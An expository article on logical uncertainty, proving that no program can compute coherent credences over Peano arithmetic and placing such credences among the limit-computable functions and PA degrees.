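# Uncomputable credences over formal statements and the modelling of bounded agents

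## Sentences, proofs, programs and degrees of belief

A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a claim, where 0 means certainty that the claim is false and 1 means certainty that it is true. Probability theory has rules for how credences should fit together and how evidence should change them. These rules work well for coins, diseases and the weather, but less well for mathematics. Qiaochu Yuan (2016) observes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that most people who have to guess the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π will put a credence of about 1/10 on each possible digit. Yet the digit is not random, because the definition of π determines it, and people lack only the computing power to work it out.

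Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish logical from empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer that runs a known program. An onlooker may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss decided the input. This uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will help. If the onlooker knows the input but has not had time to work out what the program does with it, the uncertainty is logical and can be resolved by thinking, without any new observation.

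According to *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026), Hilary Putnam wanted a logic of degrees of belief to meet two requirements. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which suggests that it should contain arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible to a reasoner, ideally by computation. These requirements conflict because no program can compute credences over arithmetic that respect logical proof. Anyone modelling a reasoner mathematically, or an agent that acts on its reasoning, therefore has to choose between an uncomputable ideal and something weaker that a machine could run. Stating the conflict exactly requires some logic, some theory of computation and, for the agents, a little game theory.

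### Arithmetic as a formal language

A formal language is a fixed set of symbols with exact rules for which strings of them count as formulas. The language of arithmetic has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the number after", signs for addition, multiplication, equality and order, variables such as x and y, and the logical words "not", "and", "or", "if … then", "for every" and "there is". The number 4 is written SSSS0. The formula x + x = SSSS0 makes no definite claim, because x has no specified value. Adding "there is an x such that" in front turns it into a sentence, which is a formula with no free variables, and this sentence is true.

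Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers in this language. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) builds it in two layers. The lower layer, Robinson arithmetic, has seven axioms besides the usual ones for equality:

- Different numbers have different successors, and 0 is the only number that is not a successor.
- x ≤ y holds exactly when some number z gives z + x = y.
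- For addition, x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y).
- For multiplication, x × 0 = 0 and x × Sy = (x × y) + x.

The upper layer is induction, which has one axiom for every formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A theorem is a sentence at the end of a proof, and PA refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation. Because checking a proof is mechanical, a program can list all the theorems by going through every finite string of symbols, shortest first, and printing the last line of each string that is a proof. Every theorem eventually appears on the list, but a sentence's absence so far doesn't show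 that it is unprovable, because its proof may just be long.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. We assume below that PA is consistent and, more strongly, that its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers.

### Programs as numbers

PA's sentences are about numbers, so a claim about a program must be translated into a claim about numbers. Every formula and every program is a finite string of symbols, and a fixed scheme can turn any such string into a number and back. Kurt Gödel, who introduced the method, used products of primes. A commenter under Scott Aaronson's blog post *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines* suggested saving the formula as a text file and reading the file as one long binary number, which is easier to picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the choice of scheme hardly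 matters as long as a machine can translate in both directions.

The same trick encodes every step of a program's run in a single number. "Program p prints 7" can then be written as a sentence of arithmetic, "there is a number that codes a complete run of p ending in the output 7." Garrabrant and colleagues stress that nobody has to run p to write this sentence down. It spells out p's instructions, so it can be short even if p would take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

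PA proves the output of every program that halts. Suppose p halts and prints 7. Its run is a finite table in which the first line gives the starting state, each later line follows from the one before by p's instructions, and the last line shows the 7. Some number n codes this table. Checking that n codes such a run takes finitely many sums, products and comparisons of particular numbers, and the axioms of Robinson arithmetic are enough to prove each result. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, the second addition axiom turns SS0 + SS0 into S(SS0 + S0) and then into SS(SS0 + 0), and the first addition axiom turns that into SSSS0. PA therefore proves that some number codes a run of p that prints 7.

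*An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* proves the general theorem, which logicians call Σ-completeness. Roughly, Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction axioms, proves every true sentence of the form "some number passes this finite check". PA also proves that a program cannot end with two different outputs. So if p prints 7, PA refutes "p prints 3".

A program that runs for ever has no finite table to check. For many such programs, like obvious loops, PA can still prove that they never halt. But it cannot do so for all of them, for a reason that goes back to Alan Turing.

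### The halting problem and the sentences PA leaves open

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any given program, whether it ever halts. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 3* proves it by assuming that some program H solves the problem and deriving a contradiction. H can be used to build a second program, D, which takes the code of any program q as input. D uses H to determine whether q halts when given its own code, then loops forever if q halts and halts if q doesn't. When D runs on its own code, it therefore halts if and only if it doesn't halt. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

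Theorists find it useful to imagine a halting oracle, a device that determines whether any given program halts, and to ask what an ordinary program could compute with access to one.

Turing's result implies that PA neither proves nor refutes some sentences. If PA proved or refuted "p halts" for every program p, a program could solve the halting problem by listing PA's theorems until one answer appeared. So there are programs for which PA proves neither answer. All of them run for ever, because PA proves "p halts" for every program p that halts. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (2019) and Aaronson both derive Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in this way. This short argument assumes that PA's theorems about halting are true, but *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* shows how to modify it so that it needs only PA's consistency.

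A more meaningful sentence is the consistency of PA, which in coded form reads "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that PA cannot prove this sentence if PA is consistent. PA cannot refute it either, if PA's theorems are true. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore never leads to a contradiction. Aaronson calls the result a "self-hating theory". The consistency of PA is still knowable, because the standard axioms of set theory prove it fairly easily, by constructing an infinite set that behaves as the axioms of PA require.

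The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is open in a much weaker sense. A program that computes the digit eventually halts, so PA has a proof of the right answer, and the digit is open only because nobody has the means to find that proof. The same is true of any long computation that is certain to finish.

### Computable, and computable only in the limit

Credences are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so a program cannot always print one in full. Mercier and colleagues therefore use the standard definition, under which a function is computable if there is a program that takes an input and a whole number n, which sets the precision, always halts, and returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the function's value.

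Limit computability is a weaker condition than computability. A function is limit-computable if some program, given any input, produces an endless series of guesses that converge on the right value, without indicating how close the current guess is. An example is the function that is 1 if a program p halts and 0 if it does not. A computer can run p one step at a time, guess 0 while p is running, and switch to 1 if p stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but someone who sees a 0 after a billion steps cannot tell whether it is final.

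Real numbers can also be limit-computable without being computable. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) covers the best-known example, the halting probability Ω. This is the chance that a computer halts if coin flips supply its program bit by bit. A halting program L bits long contributes 2⁻ᴸ to Ω. (Each program has to mark its own end, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.) Ω is limit-computable because we can approximate it by running more and more programs for more and more steps and adding the contribution of each one that halts. Once the first n binary digits of this total agree with those of Ω, no further program of n bits or fewer can halt, because its contribution would push the total above Ω. Ω is not computable because anyone who could tell when those digits had settled could solve the halting problem for all programs of up to n bits.

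The approximations to Ω approach it from below, so each one is a lower bound. But in general the guesses can rise and fall, and a single guess gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

A program with a halting oracle can determine when a guess is close enough to the true value. It takes each guess in turn and uses the oracle to check whether a search for a later guess that differs from it by more than 2⁻ⁿ would halt. Because the guesses converge, the program eventually reaches one for which the search would never halt, and that guess is within 2⁻ⁿ of the true value. Conversely, a program without the oracle can produce guesses that converge to the result of any computation that uses it. Such a computation consults the oracle only finitely many times, and the program can guess the answers by running the programs in question for longer and longer. The limit-computable functions are therefore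 exactly those that a program with a halting oracle can compute.

### Credence functions and coherence

A credence function P assigns to every sentence A of a formal language a number P(A) from 0 to 1. So far this allows any assignment, however silly. The function is coherent if it also obeys two rules, which Mercier and colleagues state for PA and its extensions:

1. If PA proves A, then P(A) = 1.
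2. If PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

These are the familiar laws of probability, with "certain" and "incompatible" defined in terms of provability. Other familiar laws follow from them.

**P(not A) = 1 − P(A).** PA proves that A and "not A" are not both true, so by the second rule P(A or not A) = P(A) + P(not A). PA also proves "A or not A", so by the first rule P(A or not A) = 1.

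**If PA proves that A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).** In this case PA proves that A and "not B" are not both true. The second rule then gives P(A or not B) = P(A) + P(not B), which equals P(A) + 1 − P(B) by the law just derived. No credence exceeds 1, so P(A) cannot exceed P(B).

It follows that sentences which PA proves equivalent get equal credence, and that a sentence PA refutes gets 0.

A coherent reasoner can be uncertain about any sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. For example, a coherent function can give the consistency of PA a credence of 0.5 or 0.99. If the reasoner later becomes convinced that PA is consistent, the usual rule for learning from evidence applies, and Yuan uses this case as an illustration. The problem is that coherence allows no uncertainty about the sentences PA does prove or refute.

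A reasoner knows that a program q takes a thousand years to run and then prints a single digit, but has not run it. The reasoner wants to give credence 0.1 to "q prints 7" and likewise to each of the other nine digits. These credences add up to 1, as they should for ten incompatible possibilities. However, if q prints 7, then PA proves "q prints 7", and the first rule requires a credence of 1. If q prints any other digit, PA refutes "q prints 7", and the credence has to be 0. Coherence therefore never permits 0.1, and the reasoner would have to run q, or find some shortcut to its output, to learn whether the credence should be 1 or 0.

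Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, PA proves it, and so also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". By the law about implication, a coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure of this claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this demand that a reasoner be certain of every logical consequence of what it accepts. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem to at least I. J. Good in 1950. Philosophers still disagree about which part of the ideal to give up. The demand is severe even for a reasoner with a very fast computer, because it covers all computations that halt, however long they run.

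### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Logical uncertainty also arises when one agent has to predict what another will do. The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell in the table gives the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
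| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player could get a higher payoff by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium here, because either player could defect and get 3 instead of 2. If only one player cooperates, that player could defect and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2, but each gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other does.

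That reasoning treats the other player's choice as fixed and beyond the player's influence. But if the players are programs that can read each other's code before acting, "My opponent cooperates" is a sentence about a program's output, and PA either proves or refutes it as long as the opponent halts.

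## Why no program can compute coherent credences over arithmetic

No program can compute coherent credences over arithmetic, because PA proves the output of every program that halts. If one could, a second program could use it to compute the credence about its own output and then output the opposite of what that credence favors.

### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

Suppose P is a coherent credence function for PA and a program C computes it, to whatever precision is requested. Now let d be a program that takes three steps:

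1. It writes down the sentence "d prints 1".
2. It runs C on this sentence and gets a fraction c within 1/4 of the credence.
3. If c is greater than 1/2, it prints 0. Otherwise it prints 1.

The first step requires d to write a sentence about itself, which looks circular. In proving that no program solves the halting problem, Turing avoided the same difficulty by running a program on its own code. Let E be a program that takes the code of any program q and applies the three steps to the sentence "q prints 1 when given its own code". Then d is E running on E's code, and the sentence it writes is about that run.

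C always halts, so d halts too and prints either 0 or 1.

If d prints 0, PA proves that it does and refutes "d prints 1". Coherence then requires P("d prints 1") = 0, so c is at most 1/4. But d prints 0 only when c is greater than 1/2.

If d prints 1, PA proves "d prints 1". Coherence requires a credence of 1, so c is at least 3/4. But d prints 1 only when c is 1/2 or less.

Both cases are impossible, so C cannot exist.

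The truth of the sentence on which C fails is easy to check by running d, which takes barely longer than running C on that sentence. Correcting C by hand does not help. The corrected program has different code, so the construction yields a different d and a new sentence on which the corrected program fails.

### Doing without additivity

The proof relies only on theorems having high credences and refutable sentences having low ones, and never adds two credences together. The same argument therefore proves more generally that no program that always halts and returns a fraction can give every theorem of PA a value above 1/2 and every sentence that PA refutes a value of 1/2 or less.

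Suppose a program F gives a value above 1/2 to every sentence that PA proves and a value of 1/2 or less to every sentence that PA refutes. Let d be a program that computes F's value for the sentence "d prints 1", then prints 0 if that value is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If d prints 0, PA refutes the sentence, but F gave it a value above 1/2. If d prints 1, PA proves the sentence, but F gave it 1/2 or less. The argument holds whatever values F gives to sentences that PA leaves open, and even if F's values don't behave like probabilities.

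The argument depends on F returning exact fractions. Take a list of PA's theorems and define a function f as follows. If a sentence first appears as the kth theorem on the list, its value is 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. If its negation first appears as the kth theorem, its value is 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ. If neither ever appears, its value is 1/2. A program can compute f to within 2⁻ⁿ by checking only the first n theorems, because later ones change the value by less than that. So f is computable in the sense that applies to real numbers, and it puts every theorem above 1/2 and every refutable sentence below. The argument fails for f because no program can always determine from approximations whether a value is above 1/2 or exactly 1/2. It still works for approximations of coherent credences, which put theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0, because a rough approximation is enough to distinguish 1 from 0.

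The theorems and the refutable sentences of PA are computably inseparable, which means that no program can sort all sentences into two piles with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other. They are also effectively inseparable, which roughly means that a program can take any attempt at such a sorting and produce a sentence on which that attempt fails, as the construction of d does. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (2022) describes effective inseparability as an effective version of essential incompleteness. A theory is essentially incomplete if none of its consistent extensions with listable axioms settles every sentence.

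### Building a completion from credences

A different proof does use additivity. It turns a computable coherent credence function into a computable completion of PA, then shows that no such completion exists. A completion is a consistent extension of PA that contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. The sentences it adds to PA may be false.

Let C again compute a coherent function P, and let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be a list of all sentences. The credences in A₁ and "not A₁" add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. A program can find a positive one by running C on both sentences with increasing precision. If C returns a fraction greater than 2⁻ⁿ for one of them at a precision of 2⁻ⁿ, the true credence in that sentence must be above 0. The program then adds this sentence, B₁, to the completion.

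The program next considers "B₁ and A₂" and "B₁ and not A₂". These are incompatible and together cover every way for B₁ to be true, so their credences add up to P(B₁). Since P(B₁) is positive, at least one of these credences is positive. The program waits until it can verify that one of them is positive, then adds A₂ or "not A₂" accordingly. It continues through the whole list this way, always keeping the joint credence in everything it has added above 0.

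The resulting collection is consistent with PA. If PA and the added sentences led to a contradiction, the proof would use only finitely many of the added sentences, and PA would refute their conjunction. That conjunction would then have credence 0, but the program kept its credence positive. The collection also contains every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has credence 0, so the program can never verify that its credence is positive. A program can determine whether any given sentence is in the collection by running the procedure until it reaches that sentence.

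Often a sentence and its negation both have positive credence. If P gives the consistency of PA a credence of 0.99, the procedure could in principle add either the consistency statement or its negation, depending on which credence it verifies to be positive first. Either choice is fine, because a completion only has to be consistent, not true.

### Why PA has no computable completion

The halting problem does not directly rule out a computable completion of PA, because completions can contain false sentences. If a program p runs for ever but PA cannot prove this, a completion T might contain "p halts", and a program that used T to decide whether p halts could get the wrong answer. The proof needs a sentence that PA proves in one case and refutes in the opposite case, so that PA determines whether T contains it in both.

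When run on their own code, some programs print 1, some print 0, and the rest print something else or never halt. If a program q prints 1, PA proves the sentence "q prints 1 when given its own code", so T contains it. If q prints 0, PA refutes the sentence, so T does not contain it.

Suppose a program K could determine which sentences T contains. Let r be a program that takes the code of any program q and uses K to check whether T contains the sentence "q prints 1 when given its own code". If T contains the sentence, r prints 0; otherwise, it prints 1. K always halts, so r does too. If r prints 1 on its own code, T contains the sentence about r, so r must print 0, which is a contradiction. If r prints 0 on its own code, T does not contain the sentence, so r must print 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore K does not exist, and PA has no computable completion.

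In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Aaronson describes a closely related task that no program can do, which he calls the consistent guessing problem. The input is a program that may accept, reject or run for ever. If the program accepts or rejects, the guesser must say which. If it runs for ever, the guesser must still give one of those two answers, but either is allowed.

The idea is much older than the exam. According to *Godel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* (2012), Stephen Kleene published the corresponding "symmetric form" of Gödel's theorem in 1950. *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky* (2020) reports that Andrei Kolmogorov connected incompleteness to the theory of algorithms soon afterwards, probably independently. In that version, arithmetic cannot be completed because programs can list two inseparable sets, and a program can translate membership in one into provability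 in arithmetic and membership in the other into refutability.

### Theorem 6 and its forerunner

Mercier and colleagues use completions in their argument. In Theorem 6 of their paper (June 2026 version), they state that no coherent credence function over arithmetic is Σ₁-definable or Π₁-definable. They explain that a program can approach the values of a Σ₁ function from below, so it always has a lower bound on the probability, and the values of a Π₁ function from above.

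For coherent functions, this is equivalent to saying that no program can compute the credences. Suppose a program can produce lower bounds that converge to the credence in every sentence. Since P(A) = 1 − P(not A), its lower bounds for "not A" give upper bounds for A. The program can therefore compute the credence in A to any desired precision by improving both bounds until they are close enough.

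Their proof first converts the credences into a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, where the nth digit records whether the nth sentence holds. It then follows one string digit by digit, at each point choosing a continuation verified to have positive probability, and shows that this string describes a completion of PA. They derive from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no completion is Σ₁-definable or Π₁-definable.

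Philosophers had reached a similar conclusion earlier. Mount (2016), in *We Turing Machines Can't Even Be Locally Ideal Bayesians*, credits Vann McGee with the argument that Bayesianism conflicts with computationalism because Robinson arithmetic is essentially undecidable. (A theory is essentially undecidable if no program can decide what follows from it or from any of its consistent extensions.) McGee's argument also assumes that rationality can only require what an agent is able to do, but the mathematical theorem does not depend on this.

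The completion proof covers some theories that the program d does not. *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) cites an example that Andrzej Ehrenfeucht published in 1961, a theory that has no computable completion although a program can separate its theorems from its refutable sentences. For such a theory, a program can assign 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, but it cannot also make the credences additive, because it could then compute a completion. The impossibility result therefore depends on additivity for such a theory, though not for PA.

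### The gap in the quick argument

People often give a shorter argument. No program can determine, for every sentence, whether PA proves it, because such a program could solve the halting problem by checking whether PA proves "p halts". A coherent credence function gives every theorem a credence of 1, so a program that computed the credences would have to recognise theorems, which is impossible. Mercier and colleagues give a version of this argument in their conclusion to explain why the result is not too surprising, but Theorem 6 does not rest on it. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) likewise supports the claim that coherent credences are uncomputable only by pointing out that they give 1 to every theorem.

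The conclusion is right, but the argument has a gap. A program that computes a real number only approximates it, and approximations cannot in general show that the number equals 1. If the program returns 1 at a precision of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the true credence might still be 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰. More precision would rule out that value but leave others closer to 1. So a program could compute every credence to any precision without being able to determine which sentences have a credence of exactly 1.

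Exact values would not be enough either, because coherence allows a credence of 1 in sentences that PA cannot prove, such as the sentence stating that PA is consistent. *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* lists "credence 1 only for provable sentences" as a very basic desirable property, but coherence does not require it.

This extra demand repairs the quick argument. A program could list PA's theorems while computing the credence in a given sentence more and more precisely. If the sentence is a theorem, it eventually appears on the list. If it isn't, its credence is below 1, and some approximation eventually shows this. The program would therefore decide what PA proves. But this argument only rules out computing credence functions that reserve certainty for theorems, whereas d and the completion proof rule out computing any coherent one. They avoid the gap because neither has to check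 whether a credence is exactly 1. The program d only has to distinguish values near 1 from values near 0, and the completion procedure only has to verify that a credence is above 0.

### Which premises matter

The usual statement of the result has five premises:

1. The theory is consistent, and a program can list its axioms.
2. The theory contains enough arithmetic.
3. The credence function covers every sentence of the language.
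4. The credences respect proof, as coherence requires.
5. A program computes the credences.

**Consistency and listable axioms.** Dropping the consistency premise does not make coherent credences computable. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence and its negation, so no function, computable or not, is coherent with respect to it. Dropping the premise that a program can list the axioms does not help either. If every true sentence of arithmetic were an axiom, no program could list the axioms, but the credences would still have to respect everything PA proves, so the argument using d would still apply. Gödel's theorem needs listable axioms, since the set of all true sentences is complete, but neither proof about credences needs them.

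The result does not hold for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the standard axioms of this theory prove or refute every sentence in its language, and that a program can determine which. Giving credence 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the false ones is therefore both coherent and computable. The theory is too weak to describe the runs of arbitrary programs, so it cannot express the sentence "d prints 1". Computing these credences can still be impractical, since the time needed to decide some of these sentences grows at least doubly exponentially with their length, as Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974.

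The theorem requires the reasoner to accept strong enough axioms about numbers, not just to use the language of arithmetic. Suppose a reasoner uses the full language but accepts only the laws of logic. It can then give credence 1 to every sentence that is true in a world with a single object, which serves as 0, as its own successor and as the result of every sum and product. A program can check any sentence in this world, because "for every x" covers only one object. The resulting credences respect all of first-order logic, although they make 0 = S0 certain. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* therefore states the theorem too broadly when it says that no computable distribution can be coherent with respect to first-order logic.

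Very little arithmetic is enough for this result. The theory R, which logicians often use, is weaker than Robinson arithmetic. Instead of general laws of addition and multiplication, it has an endless list of facts such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 × 3 = 6, along with axioms specifying which numbers come before each given number. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) traces the inseparability of R's theorems and refutable sentences to work by Raymond Smullyan in 1958. *There are no minimal effectively inseparable theories* (2022) notes that every consistent extension of R with listable axioms is effectively inseparable, and proves that there is always a weaker theory with the same property. *Finding the limit of incompleteness I* (2019) discusses a theory weaker than R that is essentially undecidable because it can represent every computable function. So a theory has enough arithmetic if it can represent computations,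 and there is no natural minimum.

Credences become computable if they cover only bounded sentences of arithmetic rather than all sentences. In a bounded sentence, every "for every x" or "there is an x" comes with an explicit limit, such as "below 1,000". Checking such a sentence takes finitely many steps, so a program can give 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones. "Program q prints 7 within a million steps" can be written as a bounded sentence, but "q prints 7" sets no limit on the length of the run. Mercier and colleagues reject this "draconian restriction" because it gives up most of the expressive power that made arithmetic attractive. The restriction has to be severe because the sentence on which C fails is very simple, with only one unbounded "there is" at the front.

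A program can easily satisfy just one of the two rules of coherence. For instance, it can give every sentence a credence of 1, which makes all the theorems certain but breaks additivity.

A more interesting option respects only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". It treats every sentence that is not built from others with these words as an independent toss of a fair coin. A program can then find the credence in any compound sentence by going through the finitely many ways its coins could land. The credences add up properly, and "A or not A" always gets 1. But 2 + 2 = 4 gets only 1/2, because it is not built from other sentences with these words and so counts as a single coin toss.

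One could correct many of these credences and still have a computable function, but *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out a limit. An assignment of this kind is a probability distribution over outcomes, each of which makes every sentence true or false in line with propositional logic. If a program can compute the distribution, the outcomes consistent with arithmetic have a total probability of 0.

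We can prove this using the program d. Suppose the consistent outcomes had positive total probability. By a standard theorem of measure theory, some finite set of verdicts on particular sentences, itself of positive probability, would raise the chance of a consistent outcome above 3/4. Conditional on those verdicts, every theorem of PA would have probability above 3/4 and every refutable sentence probability below 1/4. A program could compute these conditional probabilities, and d would then defeat it.

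Without the fifth premise, computability, coherent credences are easy to find. For any completion of PA, assigning 1 to the sentences it contains and 0 to the others gives a coherent credence function, and a weighted average of several such functions gives values in between. Some of these functions are limit-computable.

### What programs can still do

The theorem rules out a single program that gives coherent credences to all sentences. For any finite set of sentences, though, there is a program that gives them coherent credences, because a programmer could in principle store their values under some completion in a table. Choosing the right values may be hard, but the program only has to look them up.

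A coherent credence function is uncomputable as a whole, but each of its values can be a computable number. In a credence function that comes from a completion, for example, every value is 0 or 1. Mount gets a stronger result by also requiring countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinitely many incompatible propositions. Mount uses a Specker sequence to construct a specific proposition in which a Bayesian agent must have an uncomputable credence. A Specker sequence is a computable sequence of computable numbers whose limit is uncomputable, such as the lower bounds on the halting probability Ω.

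A program can also assign a credence to every sentence if it is allowed to break the rules of coherence. For example, it could search for a proof or a refutation for a million steps, then return 1 if it found a proof, 0 if it found a refutation, and otherwise a default estimate, such as 1/10 for a claim that a long computation ends in a particular digit. This program always halts, and it gives equal credences to the ten possible outputs of the thousand-year computation, which coherence forbids.

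The construction of d still applies to this program. Suppose its default for "d prints 1" is 1/2 and a million steps are too few to find a proof. Then d prints 1, and PA proves a sentence to which the program gave only 1/2. But a similar program with a longer search would find the proof and return 1, so the first program was wrong because of its time limit, not because the sentence is especially obscure. A program can also keep revising its credences as it finds more proofs. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues do this, and their credences become coherent in the limit.

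## How far beyond computation coherent credences lie

Uncomputability comes in degrees. A program with a halting oracle can answer some questions that no ordinary program can, but there are others it still cannot answer. Coherent credences over arithmetic lie near the bottom of this scale, since some of them can be computed with less than a halting oracle. But if the credence that all numbers have a property must also equal the limit, as n grows, of the credence that the first n numbers have it, then no level of the scale is high enough to compute such credences.

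### Reaching a completion by guessing

Every completion of PA yields a coherent credence function, so a program that can approach a completion by repeated guesses can also approach coherent credences. Mercier and colleagues use a standard construction named after Adolf Lindenbaum. Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 how to carry it out inside PA.

One can construct a completion of PA by listing all sentences as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and deciding them in order. Each sentence is accepted unless it contradicts PA together with the decisions already made, in which case its negation is accepted instead. The result is a completion because it is consistent and decides every sentence. A program cannot carry this out directly, because however long it searches without finding a contradiction, a longer proof might still contain one.

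The program can make provisional decisions, though. At stage s, it goes through the list from the start and accepts each sentence unless one of the first s proofs derives a contradiction from PA, that sentence and the earlier decisions of the same stage. Suppose A₁ is "p never halts" and A₂ is "p prints 7", where p in fact prints 3 after a very long run. The program starts by accepting both. It soon finds a proof that they contradict each other, so it keeps A₁ and rejects A₂. Much later it finds a proof that p halts, so it rejects A₁ and accepts A₂ again. Finally it finds a proof that p does not print 7 and rejects A₂ as well. If we write 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the decisions go from 11 to 10, then 01, then 00.

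These strings count down from 3 to 0 when read as binary numbers. With any list, the number gets smaller whenever the decisions change from one stage to the next. The earliest decision to change must go from 1 to 0, because the decisions before it stayed the same and only a new contradiction found by the longer search could change it. Later digits can change either way, but the number still gets smaller. A string of n binary digits can get smaller at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, so the first n decisions change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times and then stay fixed.

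No program can compute, for each n, a stage by which the first n decisions are final. Such a program could run the procedure up to that stage and read off the completion, but PA has no computable completion.

If the list opens with the false sentence "PA is inconsistent", the procedure accepts it and never retracts it, because PA cannot refute it.

### Credences strictly between 0 and 1

The usual rule for updating on evidence cannot change a credence function that takes only the values 0 and 1. Given evidence E, the rule replaces the credence in A with P(A and E)/P(E). If P(E) is 1, every credence stays the same, and if P(E) is 0, the ratio is undefined.

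Mercier and colleagues avoid this in their Theorem 5 by mixing several completions. They add different observation sentences to PA, extend each resulting theory to a completion, and give the completions positive weights that add up to 1. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the completions that contain it. Theorems are in all the completions, so they get credence 1. No completion contains two incompatible sentences, so the credences add up as coherence requires.

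For example, suppose three completions have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two contain "the first ball is red", and only the first contains "every ball is red". The credence that every ball is red starts at 0.5. Learning that the first ball is red eliminates the third completion and raises the credence to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The mixture is still limit-computable, because for each sentence the guesses about all three completions eventually settle.

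A mixture of k completions allows at most k − 1 updates that change any credence, because each such update eliminates at least one completion. An infinite mixture doesn't have this limit. To build one, for each i we move the sentence Aᵢ to the top of the list, run the construction, and give the resulting completion weight 2⁻ⁱ. If Aᵢ is consistent with PA, this completion contains it, so Aᵢ gets credence at least 2⁻ⁱ. The mixture therefore gives credence 0 only to sentences that PA refutes and 1 only to theorems of PA. It is also limit-computable, because the first n completions determine every credence to within 2⁻ⁿ.

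Random sampling is another way to mix completions. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a coherent credence function based on drawing sentences at random. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later version, by Demski, Benja Fallenstein and the post's author, that draws programs instead. Both functions are limit-computable.

### Less than a halting oracle

A program with a halting oracle can compute any limit-computable function, so a halting oracle is enough for coherent credences. A program with access to any coherent credence function can build a completion of PA, using the procedure from the proof that no program computes such credences, and every completion is itself a coherent credence function with values 0 and 1. Coherence therefore requires exactly the computing power needed to compute some completion of PA. Logicians call the levels of computing power that suffice for this the PA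 degrees.

The completion T that the guessing procedure reaches is as powerful as a halting oracle. To learn from T whether a program p halts, we write a second program e that runs p. If p halts after t steps, e looks up the procedure's decision on "e prints 1" at stage t, then prints 0 if the decision was to accept and 1 if it was to reject. Either way, PA proves that the decision was wrong, so it must change after stage t. We then run the procedure until its decisions on every sentence up to and including "e prints 1" agree with T. Since the decisions only count down, they cannot leave these values and come back, so they are final. If p has not halted by that stage, it never will, because halting later would force the decision on "e prints 1" to change again.

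Other completions are weaker. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved this in 1972 with their low basis theorem, whose proof uses a halting oracle to choose a completion. The construction takes in turn each program that can consult a completion while it runs. If some completion still under consideration would keep the program running for ever, the construction discards every completion on which it would halt. Otherwise, the program halts on every remaining completion. A halting oracle can decide which case holds, because when no completion would keep the program running for ever, a finite search is enough to show it. In the end a single completion remains, and the halting oracle has determined which programs halt when they consult that completion.

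This completion cannot be as powerful as a halting oracle. If it were, a program with a halting oracle could decide which programs with a halting oracle halt. Turing's argument that no ordinary program can decide which ordinary programs halt also rules this out.

Mercier and colleagues describe limit computability as the best that coherent credences can achieve. They are right in terms of definability, since no program can approach such credences only from below or only from above. But the limit-computable functions range from computable functions up to the halting oracle, and some coherent credences lie strictly between the two.

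Coherent credences are harder to compute if they must assign 1 to theorems and to no other statements. A program with access to such credences can decide what PA proves, and therefore which programs halt, so computing them requires a halting oracle. A halting oracle is also enough, because the infinite mixture meets the condition and is limit-computable.

### The Gaifman condition

A coherent function can give credence 1 to every instance of a general claim and less than 1 to the claim itself. For example, for each number n, PA proves that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1. A coherent function therefore gives each of these statements credence 1, but it can still give the consistency of PA credence 0.99, or even 0.

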